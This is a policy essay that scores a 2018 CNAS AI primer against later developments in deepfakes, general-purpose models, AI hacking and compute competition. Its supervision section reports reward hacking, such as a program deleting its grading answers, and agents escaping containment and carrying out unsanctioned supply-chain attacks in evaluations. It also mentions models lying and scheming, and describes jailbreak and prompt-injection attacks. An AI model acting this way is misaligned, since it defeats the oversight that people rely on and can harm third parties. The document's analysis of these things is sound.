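# Scharre and Horowitz's 2018 AI primer for policymakers, judged in hindsight

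## The 2018 report and how its expectations can be scored

*Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to people who work on national security. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 19 June 2018. Two companion papers followed in July. Together, the three papers give a fairly full picture of what two well-placed defence analysts expected from AI more than four years before ChatGPT, when its best-known achievements were victories at Go and poker.

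Scharre had been an Army Ranger and then a Pentagon official. According to his CNAS profile, he led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and the author of a 2010 book on how military power spreads between countries. His 2024 University of Pennsylvania CV lists papers with the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock on "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. From 2022 to 2024, Horowitz directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities.

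The primer grew out of a task force on AI and national security that CNAS (2018) announced in March 2018. Scharre was its executive director, Horowitz was its research director, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was one of its two chairs. The primer was meant to get people discussing how AI would affect national security. At the launch briefing, Scharre told reporters that people were already thinking through what AI would do to medicine, transport and finance, but that he had seen less of that conversation about national security (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018).

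### One report in three parts

Most of the June primer is explanation, beginning with machine learning, which means building software that derives its behaviour from data or feedback instead of hand-written rules. Scharre and Horowitz describe the main varieties. In supervised learning, a program is trained on labelled examples, such as pictures marked "apple" or "tomato", until it can label new ones. In unsupervised learning, it finds patterns in unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning, it tries actions and keeps those that earn a higher score. They also explain neural networks, the layers of connected artificial neurons behind most recent progress, and a technique that pairs two networks, one generating fakes and the other trained to detect them.

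Scharre and Horowitz then trace the history of game-playing programs, from noughts and crosses in 1952 to chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and poker in 2017, and list practical uses of AI: sorting data, spotting anomalies, predicting and optimising. The rest of the primer is largely about what goes wrong. They describe a program that scored highest in a boat race by circling the same targets and never finishing, and two pricing bots on Amazon that drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. They warn that such systems can be brittle, opaque, biased and easy to trick, and that governments will use them anyway because they are so useful.

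The primer distinguishes narrow AI from general-purpose AI. Narrow AI is skilled in only one domain, and Scharre and Horowitz put all the AI of their day in that class. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task across domains without being rebuilt for each, and they treated it as hypothetical. The July paper on competition calls AI as a whole a "general-purpose" technology, but in the economists' sense of a technology with uses almost everywhere, like electricity. A program that only recognises faces is therefore narrow AI, even though it is part of a general-purpose technology.

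The primer contains few expectations. Its short closing passage on the future calls the outlook "highly uncertain" and names two things to watch, progress towards general systems and progress on safety. In his preface, Work also promises coverage of the security applications of AI, strategic competition between countries, and the indirect effects of AI on global security. The July papers cover all three. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), the applications paper, covers cybersecurity, propaganda, defence, intelligence and diplomacy, as well as jobs, politics and public debate. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the competition paper, examines what will make countries powerful in AI and compares China, India and Russia.

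A small sign that the three papers began as a single text is that the competition paper refers to safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", which it lacks but the June primer has. The primer is essentially a glossary, so anyone who judged it alone would miss nearly every claim that could turn out wrong.

Reading the three papers together makes it harder to tell who is responsible for each judgment. Scharre and Horowitz wrote the applications paper with Gregory Allen, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle, and the competition paper with Allen and Elsa Kania. Neither of these July papers credits its sections to individual authors, so a good or bad call in one of them can be attributed only to the whole group. Scharre and Horowitz alone are responsible for the primer.

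### Four kinds of statement

The papers mix statements that need quite different tests.

- Descriptions of AI in 2018. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in June that paired neural networks had already produced fake pictures, audio and video "indistinguishable to humans from the real thing". Only evidence from 2018 can settle that. If the fakes of the day were poor, better fakes in 2025 do not rescue the sentence.
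- Undated expectations. The July authors wrote that AI systems "will not replace human intelligence analysts" but will take over their routine work. No year is attached, so the statement can hold up in 2026 and fail in 2035.
- Dated forecasts. These are rare. The clearest is a July prediction that forged audio and video would fool ordinary people within five years.
- Recommendations. The competition paper ends with eleven, among them that the United States adopt a national AI strategy. Whether Washington did so is a matter of record. Whether the advice was good is a harder question, since it turns on what would have happened otherwise.

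Most of what people would call the report's predictions are undated expectations, usually softened with "could", "may" or "likely", which makes them hard to score. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), which CNAS published ten months before the primer, argued that words such as "likely" and "possible" make it impossible to evaluate a forecast, and that forecasters should give numbers. Horowitz had also done research on forecasting, yet the 2018 papers express likelihood in words rather than numbers.

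*Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites research in which readers took "maybe" to mean anything from 22% to 89%. Forecasting researchers commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If "likely" means 60%, the forecaster scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. If it means 90%, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81. Both are fair readings of the word, but the penalty for a miss is more than twice as large at 90%. A verdict on these papers can therefore be "right", "wrong" or "too early to tell" in a loose sense, but nobody can work out whether Scharre and Horowitz were well calibrated, meaning that things they thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

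Some of the most memorable numbers in the papers come from other sources. The July paper on applications cites the consultancy McKinsey's midpoint estimate of 400 million jobs displaced by 2030 and its high-end estimate of 800 million. It also cites an Oxford estimate that 47% of American workers might be at risk by about 2030, and one from the research firm Forrester of 24.7 million jobs lost and 14 million created by 2027. Its authors quoted these largely to show how much the estimates disagreed, and an error in McKinsey's number should be counted as McKinsey's. They also matched McKinsey's estimates for each industry with official data on workers' ages, and concluded that automation would probably hit the youngest American workers hardest. That conclusion can fairly be scored as their own prediction.

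### A forecast with a deadline

The deepfake prediction is the best one to try a proper test on. Deepfakes are forged pictures, audio or video made with machine learning. In the applications paper of 10 July 2018, the authors wrote that such forgeries still looked and sounded "noticeably wrong even to untrained individuals", but were "likely less than five years away" from being "able to fool" untrained listeners and viewers. That puts the deadline in July 2023.

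In June, three weeks before the July forecast, two of the same authors had called deepfakes indistinguishable from the real thing. That contradicts the July description, and if it were right, the forecast would have come true before anyone made it. The July wording is more careful and is the sensible one to score.

"Able to fool" could also mean either that people do no better than guessing at spotting typical forgeries or, more loosely, that good forgeries often fool them. The looser reading fits the words better because the forecast was about what the technology would be able to do, not how convincing an average forgery would be.

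On that reading, evidence arrived well before the deadline. In 2020 Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel found that good-quality deepfakes confused untrained viewers in 75.5% of cases, a result that Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, cite in their own study of video. The figure is not the success rate of deepfakes in general, but good-quality examples are enough to test a forecast about ability.

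Experiments run after the deadline are less useful, because a test with 2025 software cannot show what forgers could do in 2023. Such a test could still have refuted the forecast, since people who caught nearly every fake in 2025 would hardly have been fooled two years earlier. Besides Sarfraz and colleagues, two groups ran such tests on video. *FakeParts* (2025) reports one, and Xue, Qian and colleagues report the other in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), with data collected in November 2025. Guessing would give about 50% in each.

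| Experiment | People | What they judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FakeParts* | 80 | 20 clips each, real or altered or generated by AI | 75.3% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36 silent clips, half of them real | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real | 62.5% |

People beat chance, but only slightly in the two experiments with the lower scores. The averages also combine very different detection rates for different techniques. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers caught 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from a written description with Google's Veo 3. They accepted the other 57% of the Veo clips as real, compared with 64% of the genuine clips.

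The participants in these tests knew that some clips might be fake and were looking for flaws, so their scores are probably higher than people would achieve while scrolling through a phone. However, Xue and colleagues showed scenes such as people cooking or glaciers melting, while the July report's concern was forged recordings of particular people. Viewers may know a president's face and manner far better than they know a glacier, so the scores may understate how well they would detect those forgeries.

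The evidence on voices is closer to the original worry. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), participants scored significantly above chance at detecting both faces and voices made by AI. These findings are compatible because deciding whether a voice belongs to a certain person is a different task from deciding whether a machine made it, and a fraudster only needs to fool listeners about whose voice it is.

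The forecast was right on the looser reading, and probably came true years before its deadline. It would have failed on the strict reading, because people were still doing better than guessing even in 2025 and 2026. The looser reading seems fairer, but scoring the forecast depends on how two words are interpreted, even though it has a specific date.

### Fooling the experts, and the "end of truth"

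The applications paper later went further, saying that society "may be only a few years away" from forgeries that would fool "sophisticated forgery detection experts and systems" as well as the public. It added that authentication still had the advantage in 2018. "A few years" is not a deadline, but as of December 2026 more than eight have passed, so it is reasonable to ask whether such forgeries now exist.

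Tests on ordinary viewers cannot settle the claim about human experts, which remains open. That would take a blind trial in which professional examiners, with their usual tools and access to the original files, judge a mixture of authentic recordings and forgeries from the latest generators. The trial would also have to count false alarms, since an examiner who calls everything fake will never miss a forgery. The claim about systems looks partly right. In the *FakeParts* experiment, the 80 untrained participants outperformed every automated detector in the comparison. This support is limited because a forensic laboratory, unlike a detector that looks only at a video clip, can also examine where a file came from and what happened to it on the way.

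The paper's boldest idea is that forgery could bring an "end of truth". Scharre and Horowitz use Watergate as their example. Richard Nixon's support in the Senate collapsed only after the release of tapes that recorded him condoning a cover-up, and nobody could plausibly call the tapes fake. They argue that if anyone can forge a tape, recordings will stop serving as proof, and people will fall back on whichever news source suits their side.

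This is two claims, and each needs its own evidence. To show that recordings have lost their force, we would need evidence that jurors, editors or voters dismiss genuine recordings more often than they did before 2018, and that they do so because forgery is now possible. Detection experiments offer only hints. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers took 36% of the real clips for fakes and about 43% of the fakes for real, so on the whole they erred slightly towards belief. These averages do not support the researchers' conclusion that people lean towards assuming a video is synthetic, although viewers did call real nature footage fake about half the time. Xue and colleagues, with eleven times as many participants, found almost no lean either way.

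Research on warnings also suggests that people may trust recordings too much, rather than stop trusting them altogether. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with about 1,000 participants, in which viewers rated a deepfake of a witness as less reliable if they had received a warning. But deepfakes can continue to influence people who have been warned about them, as the title of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* indicates.

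It would be even harder to show that AI caused the retreat into factional news. That would require measurements from before and after convincing forgeries became common, and a way to separate their effect from everything else that divides audiences. The July report cited an Oxford finding that Twitter users shared as much junk news as professional news during the 2016 American election. Deepfakes had nothing to do with that, so a worse ratio today would not by itself show that deepfakes had caused the change.

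## Narrow, brittle AI and the arrival of general-purpose language models

The main warning in the CNAS primer of June 2018 was about brittleness, the tendency of a capable system to fail suddenly when its context changes. Scharre and Horowitz argued that AI systems at the time were narrow. A narrow system does not understand the wider setting it works in, so it may not notice when that setting has changed. It carries on as before and can go "from super smart to super dumb in an instant". They concluded that people have to supervise such systems and be ready to step in.

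Most of Scharre and Horowitz's evidence that AI was narrow comes from games. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind, used a single algorithm to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and became superhuman at chess after four hours of playing against itself. But DeepMind had to train a separate version for each game, and nothing AlphaZero learned in one helped it in another. Scharre and Horowitz linked this limit to "catastrophic forgetting". A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and training it on a second task changes those same connections, which can erase the first skill.

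Scharre and Horowitz hedged their claim, writing that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning "at least for now". In February 2018, DeepMind had announced a single system that learned 30 tasks in a simulated environment without forgetting the earlier ones, and practice at some tasks even helped with others. Scharre and Horowitz also wrote that the AI revolution would take "decades to unfold", but they were referring to AI's effects as a whole. They did not predict when general-purpose AI would arrive, so they cannot be faulted for getting the date wrong. We can still ask whether "narrow" was a good description in 2018, and how long it remained one.

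### One model, many tasks

Scharre and Horowitz discuss games at length, from noughts and crosses to StarCraft, but never mention language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next. On 11 June 2018, eight days before the primer came out, OpenAI described its first GPT model in *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018).

OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a few thousand books, which took a month on eight graphics processors. Predicting text well requires some grasp of grammar, facts and how events tend to follow one another. OpenAI then gave the model a much smaller set of labelled examples for each task. The same core model beat the previous best on 12 of the 15 scores OpenAI listed, in tasks that included judging whether one sentence follows from another and picking the sensible ending to a story.

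Some tasks did not need the second stage. To find out whether a film review was favourable, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This gave the right answer about 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to judge reviews.

The CNAS primer calls the absence of transfer of learning "a major hurdle". GPT showed this kind of transfer by reusing what it had learned on new tasks, whereas AlphaZero reused only its method from one game to the next.

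Scharre and Horowitz's description of AI as narrow and brittle was accurate for 2018. OpenAI's blog post on the first GPT was only a week old when the primer appeared, so it would be harsh to blame two defence analysts for missing it, and the model was hardly a general-purpose system. OpenAI still adapted it separately for most tasks and listed "Still brittle generalization" among its drawbacks. Eight months later, Radford and colleagues described current AI systems as "narrow experts" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), so the people building language models agreed with Scharre and Horowitz about the state of the field.

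The primer's picture of narrow, brittle AI soon went out of date. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and Radford and colleagues introduced the model in a paper. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word on eight million web pages, but it could also answer questions, translate and summarise, because web pages contain many examples of people doing these things. GPT-2 did these tasks poorly compared with specialised systems, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could pick up a task from a few examples typed into the prompt. In November 2022, ChatGPT brought a model of this kind to the general public. By late 2026, successors to these models were moving through defended computer networks on their own.

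This approach avoids catastrophic forgetting without solving it. Developers mix all the subjects in one long training run. Users then describe their task in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's connections.

The primer contained two clues to the arrival of general-purpose language models. One was a Google translation system that had learned to translate Portuguese into Spanish from examples of Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. Scharre and Horowitz treated it as a way to cope with scarce data, but it also showed learning transferring from some language pairs to another. The other was search-engine auto-fill, which they listed among the routine uses of prediction and which does essentially what OpenAI trained GPT to do, guess how a sentence will continue.

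Other analysts also had trouble foreseeing what form progress would take. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote both July papers, had argued with Taniel Chan in a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center that AI could transform national security as nuclear weapons and aircraft had. That was a bold claim, but they did not tell officials which kind of system to watch. Around 2020, after GPT-2, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues were still quoting the primer on AlphaZero in *Policy Roundtable* to show that AI was brittle. In the same collection, the engineer Missy Cummings described an image-recognition program that mistook vehicles in unusual poses for a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. Her evidence was sound, but it came from image recognition rather than language modeling, the branch of AI that was about to dominate the field.

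The CNAS primer defines general AI as intelligent behaviour "across multiple domains", and large language models clearly meet that definition. Another passage illustrates human flexibility with someone who makes coffee, takes a call from work and then puts shoes on a toddler. A language model can do only the second of these tasks, but the definition seems a fairer test than the illustration. By that test, general AI, which was hypothetical in 2018, now exists.

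### Helping intelligence analysts

The CNAS applications paper of July 2018 predicted that AI would help human analysts but not replace them, because AI systems "generally perform poorly at reading comprehension" and lacked the common sense to interpret information. AI would transcribe and translate speech and, as it improved, summarise transcripts, leaving analysts free to "focus on understanding adversaries".

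Scharre and Horowitz were right about AI's reading ability in 2018. The first GPT set a record on RACE, a multiple-choice test on short passages, with just 59%.

The July authors were too cautious about what would come next. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), published in Foreign Policy, Scharre wrote that the American military had used AI to synthesise intelligence and help plan strikes during the war on Iran. Synthesis, which combines many reports into one picture, is much closer to understanding an adversary than transcription is. Machines now do some of the work that those authors had reserved for people.

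The prediction that AI would not replace analysts appears to be holding, since Scharre describes tools that help people plan. But his account is brief and covers a single war, and an agency could keep all its analysts while machines took over most of the analysis. A proper test would require knowing who writes the first draft of an assessment, who checks it, and how often the checker changes anything.

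### Lowering the bar for cyberattacks

The July CNAS paper was bolder about hacking. It predicted that narrow AI would make attacks easier for individuals and non-state groups, and might give them capabilities that normally required the resources of a large corporation or a state. It was referring to "script kiddies", people who cannot write attack software but can run what others have written. The paper describes tools that would each help with one stage of an attack. One was a neural network that learned which malformed files were most likely to expose a flaw in a program. Another would write deceptive emails tailored to each victim.

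The best recent evidence of AI's ability to attack computer networks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. On 1 December, AISI reported results from a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

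Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike the April network, it has no deliberately planted way in. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

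Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody helped the models during these runs. An individual could easily afford either sum, so the July authors were right, at least about cost.

However, the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network ran automated protection software, but no defenders were watching the network. AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

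Access is a bigger obstacle to script kiddies than price. AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards disabled, while members of the public get versions trained to refuse such work. An amateur could get around this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. AISI found a smaller gap in 2026, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps. It also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The evidence shows that the cost of an expert attack has collapsed for anyone with an unrestricted model, but not how many amateurs have carried one out.

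The July paper was therefore broadly right about the direction but wrong about the cause. It predicted that narrow AI would do this, but the Astra models are general-purpose. AISI regards the hacking skill of recent models as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The distinction matters in practice because a government could try to restrict a specialised hacking tool, but a general model finds flaws in programs with largely the same ability it uses to repair them.

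### Is the warning still sound?

If AI is no longer narrow, the argument for human supervision loses its first premise. The Zero Energy runs are also evidence against the idea that AI fails in unfamiliar settings. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. By contrast, the program in Cummings's example could not handle a fire truck seen from an odd angle.

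But general models are still unreliable in ways that are hard to foresee. AISI noted in 2026 that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed on a simulated network that included industrial equipment. AISI reported that it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part. A newer version completed the whole network soon afterwards.

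Language models may also make up an answer when they lack the relevant fact, and state it as fluently as a true one. This is the closest modern counterpart to the primer's claim that a system cannot detect when conditions have become unfamiliar. The primer's claim concerned a system moved to the wrong setting, whereas a language model can go wrong from one question to the next, with nothing in the setting to alert its user.

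Scharre and Horowitz also had reasons for supervision that did not depend on AI being narrow. One was reward hacking, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designer did not intend. Besides the boat that circled targets instead of racing, the CNAS primer describes a program that deleted the file of correct answers used to grade it and received a perfect score. Scharre and Horowitz also imagined that a program told to keep malware off a network might lock out the staff, because people are a major source of malware.

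In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents, built on general-purpose models, had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents*. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

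In these cases, as with the deleted answer file, a system given a task did something its designers had not permitted. Not all of them are reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires that breaking the rules earn the agent a better score. They are also more serious, because an agent that can use a network may affect people who have no part in the test, whereas the boat could do nothing outside its game.

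The evidence that such failures are becoming rarer comes largely from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and doing only what users have authorised. This claim and AISI's finding could both be true, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still break one kind more often. For someone deciding whether to give an agent access to critical software, AISI's narrower result probably matters more, because it concerns a harmful act and comes from a tester that did not build the model.

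The other danger that does not depend on narrowness is the adversarial input, data crafted to make an AI system err. In 2018, these inputs were mostly images. Researchers had made a classifier label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and had used small stickers to make a stop sign register as a speed limit sign. Attackers without access to a system's internals could train a copy to imitate its behaviour, find an image that fooled the copy, and use that image on the original. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that researchers had no workable defence.

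Attacks on language models usually consist of text. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. A "prompt injection" hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read later. This is close to what the primer called a "cognitive land mine".

Defences against jailbreaks have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also watches for risky accounts. Still, it shows why even a 91.5% refusal rate is not yet the workable defence that was missing in 2018.

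Scharre still urges caution about AI, but his reasons have changed. In 2018 he offered narrowness as a reason for caution. In April 2026 he wrote in Foreign Policy that general-purpose systems, including language models, have "novel failure modes", can be hacked and manipulated, and in some demonstrations have lied to their users and schemed against them. Some of these failures, such as scheming, require capabilities that a program that can only play Go lacks.

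The conclusion that people must supervise AI still holds, but the reasons are now reward hacking, manipulation and agents that exceed their instructions. Supervision has also become harder. Scharre and Horowitz pictured a person who sees that the environment has changed and halts the system. Cummings similarly wanted "a safety driver behind the wheel" for advanced military AI. Anyone watching the boat race could see within a minute that the boat was going in circles. But an agent that works alone for 15 hours may issue many commands that all look like ordinary work, and its supervisor has to spot the one that nobody authorised.

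## What makes a country powerful in AI: data, compute and adoption

The CNAS competition paper of July 2018 starts from the premise that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a nuclear device or a battleship. Unlike a weapon, which has one purpose, electricity gave armed forces radio and radar, improved much of their other equipment a little, and enriched the economies that paid for them. If AI resembles electricity, no single invention settles the competition, and a country can gain a great deal by using other people's inventions well.

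Horowitz (2018) had made the fuller argument two months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Under his "adoption capacity theory", how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and how much it disrupts an armed force. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy excelled at battleships and used carriers mainly to put spotter planes above them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. Horowitz feared that the United States would repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

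He sketched two possible futures. In one, armed forces would mostly use AI that resembled commercial products, such as image recognition. Companies in many countries would build it, and nobody would stay ahead for long. In the other, the most valuable uses, such as software for managing a battle, would have no civilian counterpart. Rivals would struggle to copy them, and the leading military powers would widen their lead.

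Horowitz also noted that computing power might become too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. That is roughly what happened. The best AI is commercial, as in the first future he described, but only a few companies can afford to build it.

Horowitz still held to the analogy in 2025, when he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that people looking for an AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon or the stealth bomber were missing the point. Schneider had described a rival view, common in Silicon Valley, that artificial general intelligence would be a moment like the Manhattan Project. Horowitz replied that this view depends on AI improving in one sudden jump and on governments being able to use a breakthrough as soon as a company makes it.

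Progress since 2018 has come through a long series of better models, which fits his view. But the analogy has a weakness, because many countries could build power stations, while very few companies can make the best AI chips, and a government can block their sales.

### Six candidates for the new oil

The combustion engine made access to oil a source of national power. The July paper lists six things that AI might similarly make sources of power, but acknowledges that it was too early to know.

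- **Data.** Countries would need large amounts of the right kind, because phone records do not help a program recognise tanks in satellite pictures.
- **Talent.** New PhDs in the field could already earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- **Compute.** This is the computing power used to train and run AI.
- **Organisations able to adopt AI.** They need trained people and a plan for using the technology.
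- **Public-private cooperation.** Companies led the field, so governments would have to work with them.
- **Willingness to act.** A country that restricts the use of health records, for example, protects privacy but may lose useful applications.

### Data or compute?

The July paper put data first on its list, and its recommendations call data "the fuel" of advanced narrow AI. It argued that China had an advantage because state control of the internet let it harvest data more systematically. The paper also said that some of the most advanced applications were impossible without a great deal of compute, which later became the main focus of American policy.

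Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. It has done so "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme. In January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including a cap on shipments of each product at half the amount sold for use in the United States.

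Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure how far behind China is in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could handle from the size and number of the cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 working Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The uncertainty is large, with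 a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as the Horinger data centre in China does now. Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data centre directory, projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

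This compares two sites rather than two countries. For overall supply, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they expect export controls to keep it from catching up. But the gap between Chinese and American developers is smaller than that ratio suggests, because Chinese developers have used Nvidia's chips too. Citing reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad. This access was vital in training its Kimi K3 model.

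American companies are also spending on a scale that few others can match. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of as much as $740 billion for the year (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

The list of six omits electricity, although the July paper mentions that training uses a lot of it. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, report that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but Horinger suggests that it cannot make up for having too few chips.

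Data still matters, though often not the kind the July report covered. Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of the best American ones, a technique called distillation. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. The most valuable data for a Chinese developer may therefore be an American model's answers, and state control of China's internet doesn't help developers get them.

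The 2018 account of data holds up better for military image recognition. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example in a podcast by Klonick, Feldstein and Patja (2026), *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think*. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, began as a project to analyse drone video. During its development, models that were right 70% of the time in dry places such as Afghanistan fell below 30% in the forests of the Philippines. As the July authors' remark about the "right type of data" implies, the developers needed pictures of forests, and more pictures of Afghanistan would presumably not have helped much.

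### Two countries in front

The July paper's authors expected competition in AI to be "much more multipolar" than the space race, which had only two contestants. They pointed to investment in Israel, Russia, Singapore and South Korea. They also cited Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google's business in China, who predicted a "duopoly" of the United States and China, but they argued that other countries would also have opportunities.

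Lee was right about the frontier, where the strongest public models are American and their closest rivals are Chinese. According to Parekh, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek privately estimated the American lead at three to six months in October 2026, and thought it could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. This account is second-hand, but the researchers had little reason to overstate their competitors' lead.

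The investment figures in the CNAS paper already suggested a duopoly of the United States and China. Billions of dollars were going into AI in those two countries, while India's AI start-ups raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017 and investment in Russia was about $12.5 million.

Other countries have become important as places to put chips. The November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because American officials fear that chips sent there will end up serving China. Singapore, praised in the July paper as the leading investor in AI in Southeast Asia, now needs American approval to import chips, with exceptions for American companies.

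*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2018, also correctly called the competition "multisector". Several American companies compete at the frontier, and several Chinese companies are close behind. The field is much more crowded than the space race was if you count companies rather than countries.

### Models spread more easily than military systems

The July paper described AI as both hardware and software. Training an advanced system takes a lot of hardware, but the finished product is software and "could diffuse more easily". How far it spread would depend partly on whether its makers were willing to share it.

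Chinese developers now publish the best open-weight models. According to Parekh, Chinese models also led worldwide use this year on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The July paper was right that trained models would spread, though the most important suppliers turned out to be companies in a country that was itself short of chips.

American policy has followed the same division between hardware and software. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The November 2026 rule removed that provision and tightened controls on chips.

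Distillation lets abilities spread even when a company keeps its weights secret. In his interview with Horowitz, Schneider estimated that DeepSeek was about three months behind, whereas he said copying the hydrogen bomb during the Cold War took about three years.

Feldstein replies that an army cannot download a targeting system. Klonick and colleagues list what one requires. Surveillance has to supply fresh information about moving targets from satellites, intercepted calls and social media. Engineers have to train the software for the local terrain. The army needs somewhere to store and process the data, and a command system that can turn identified targets into strikes. Feldstein expects only a few highly capable militaries to have all of this in the near future, although he thinks AI inside individual weapons will spread faster.

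Feldstein accepts that technology spreads more easily than it used to. In a conversation with Hendrix (2026), *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*, he contrasts the closed government laboratories of the Cold War with today's open commercial technology, which helped Ukraine resist Russia.

In 2018, Horowitz similarly predicted that image recognition would be easy to copy but battle management would be hard. His example of image recognition was Maven, which has since become a system for choosing targets and preparing strikes and is now much closer to battle management.

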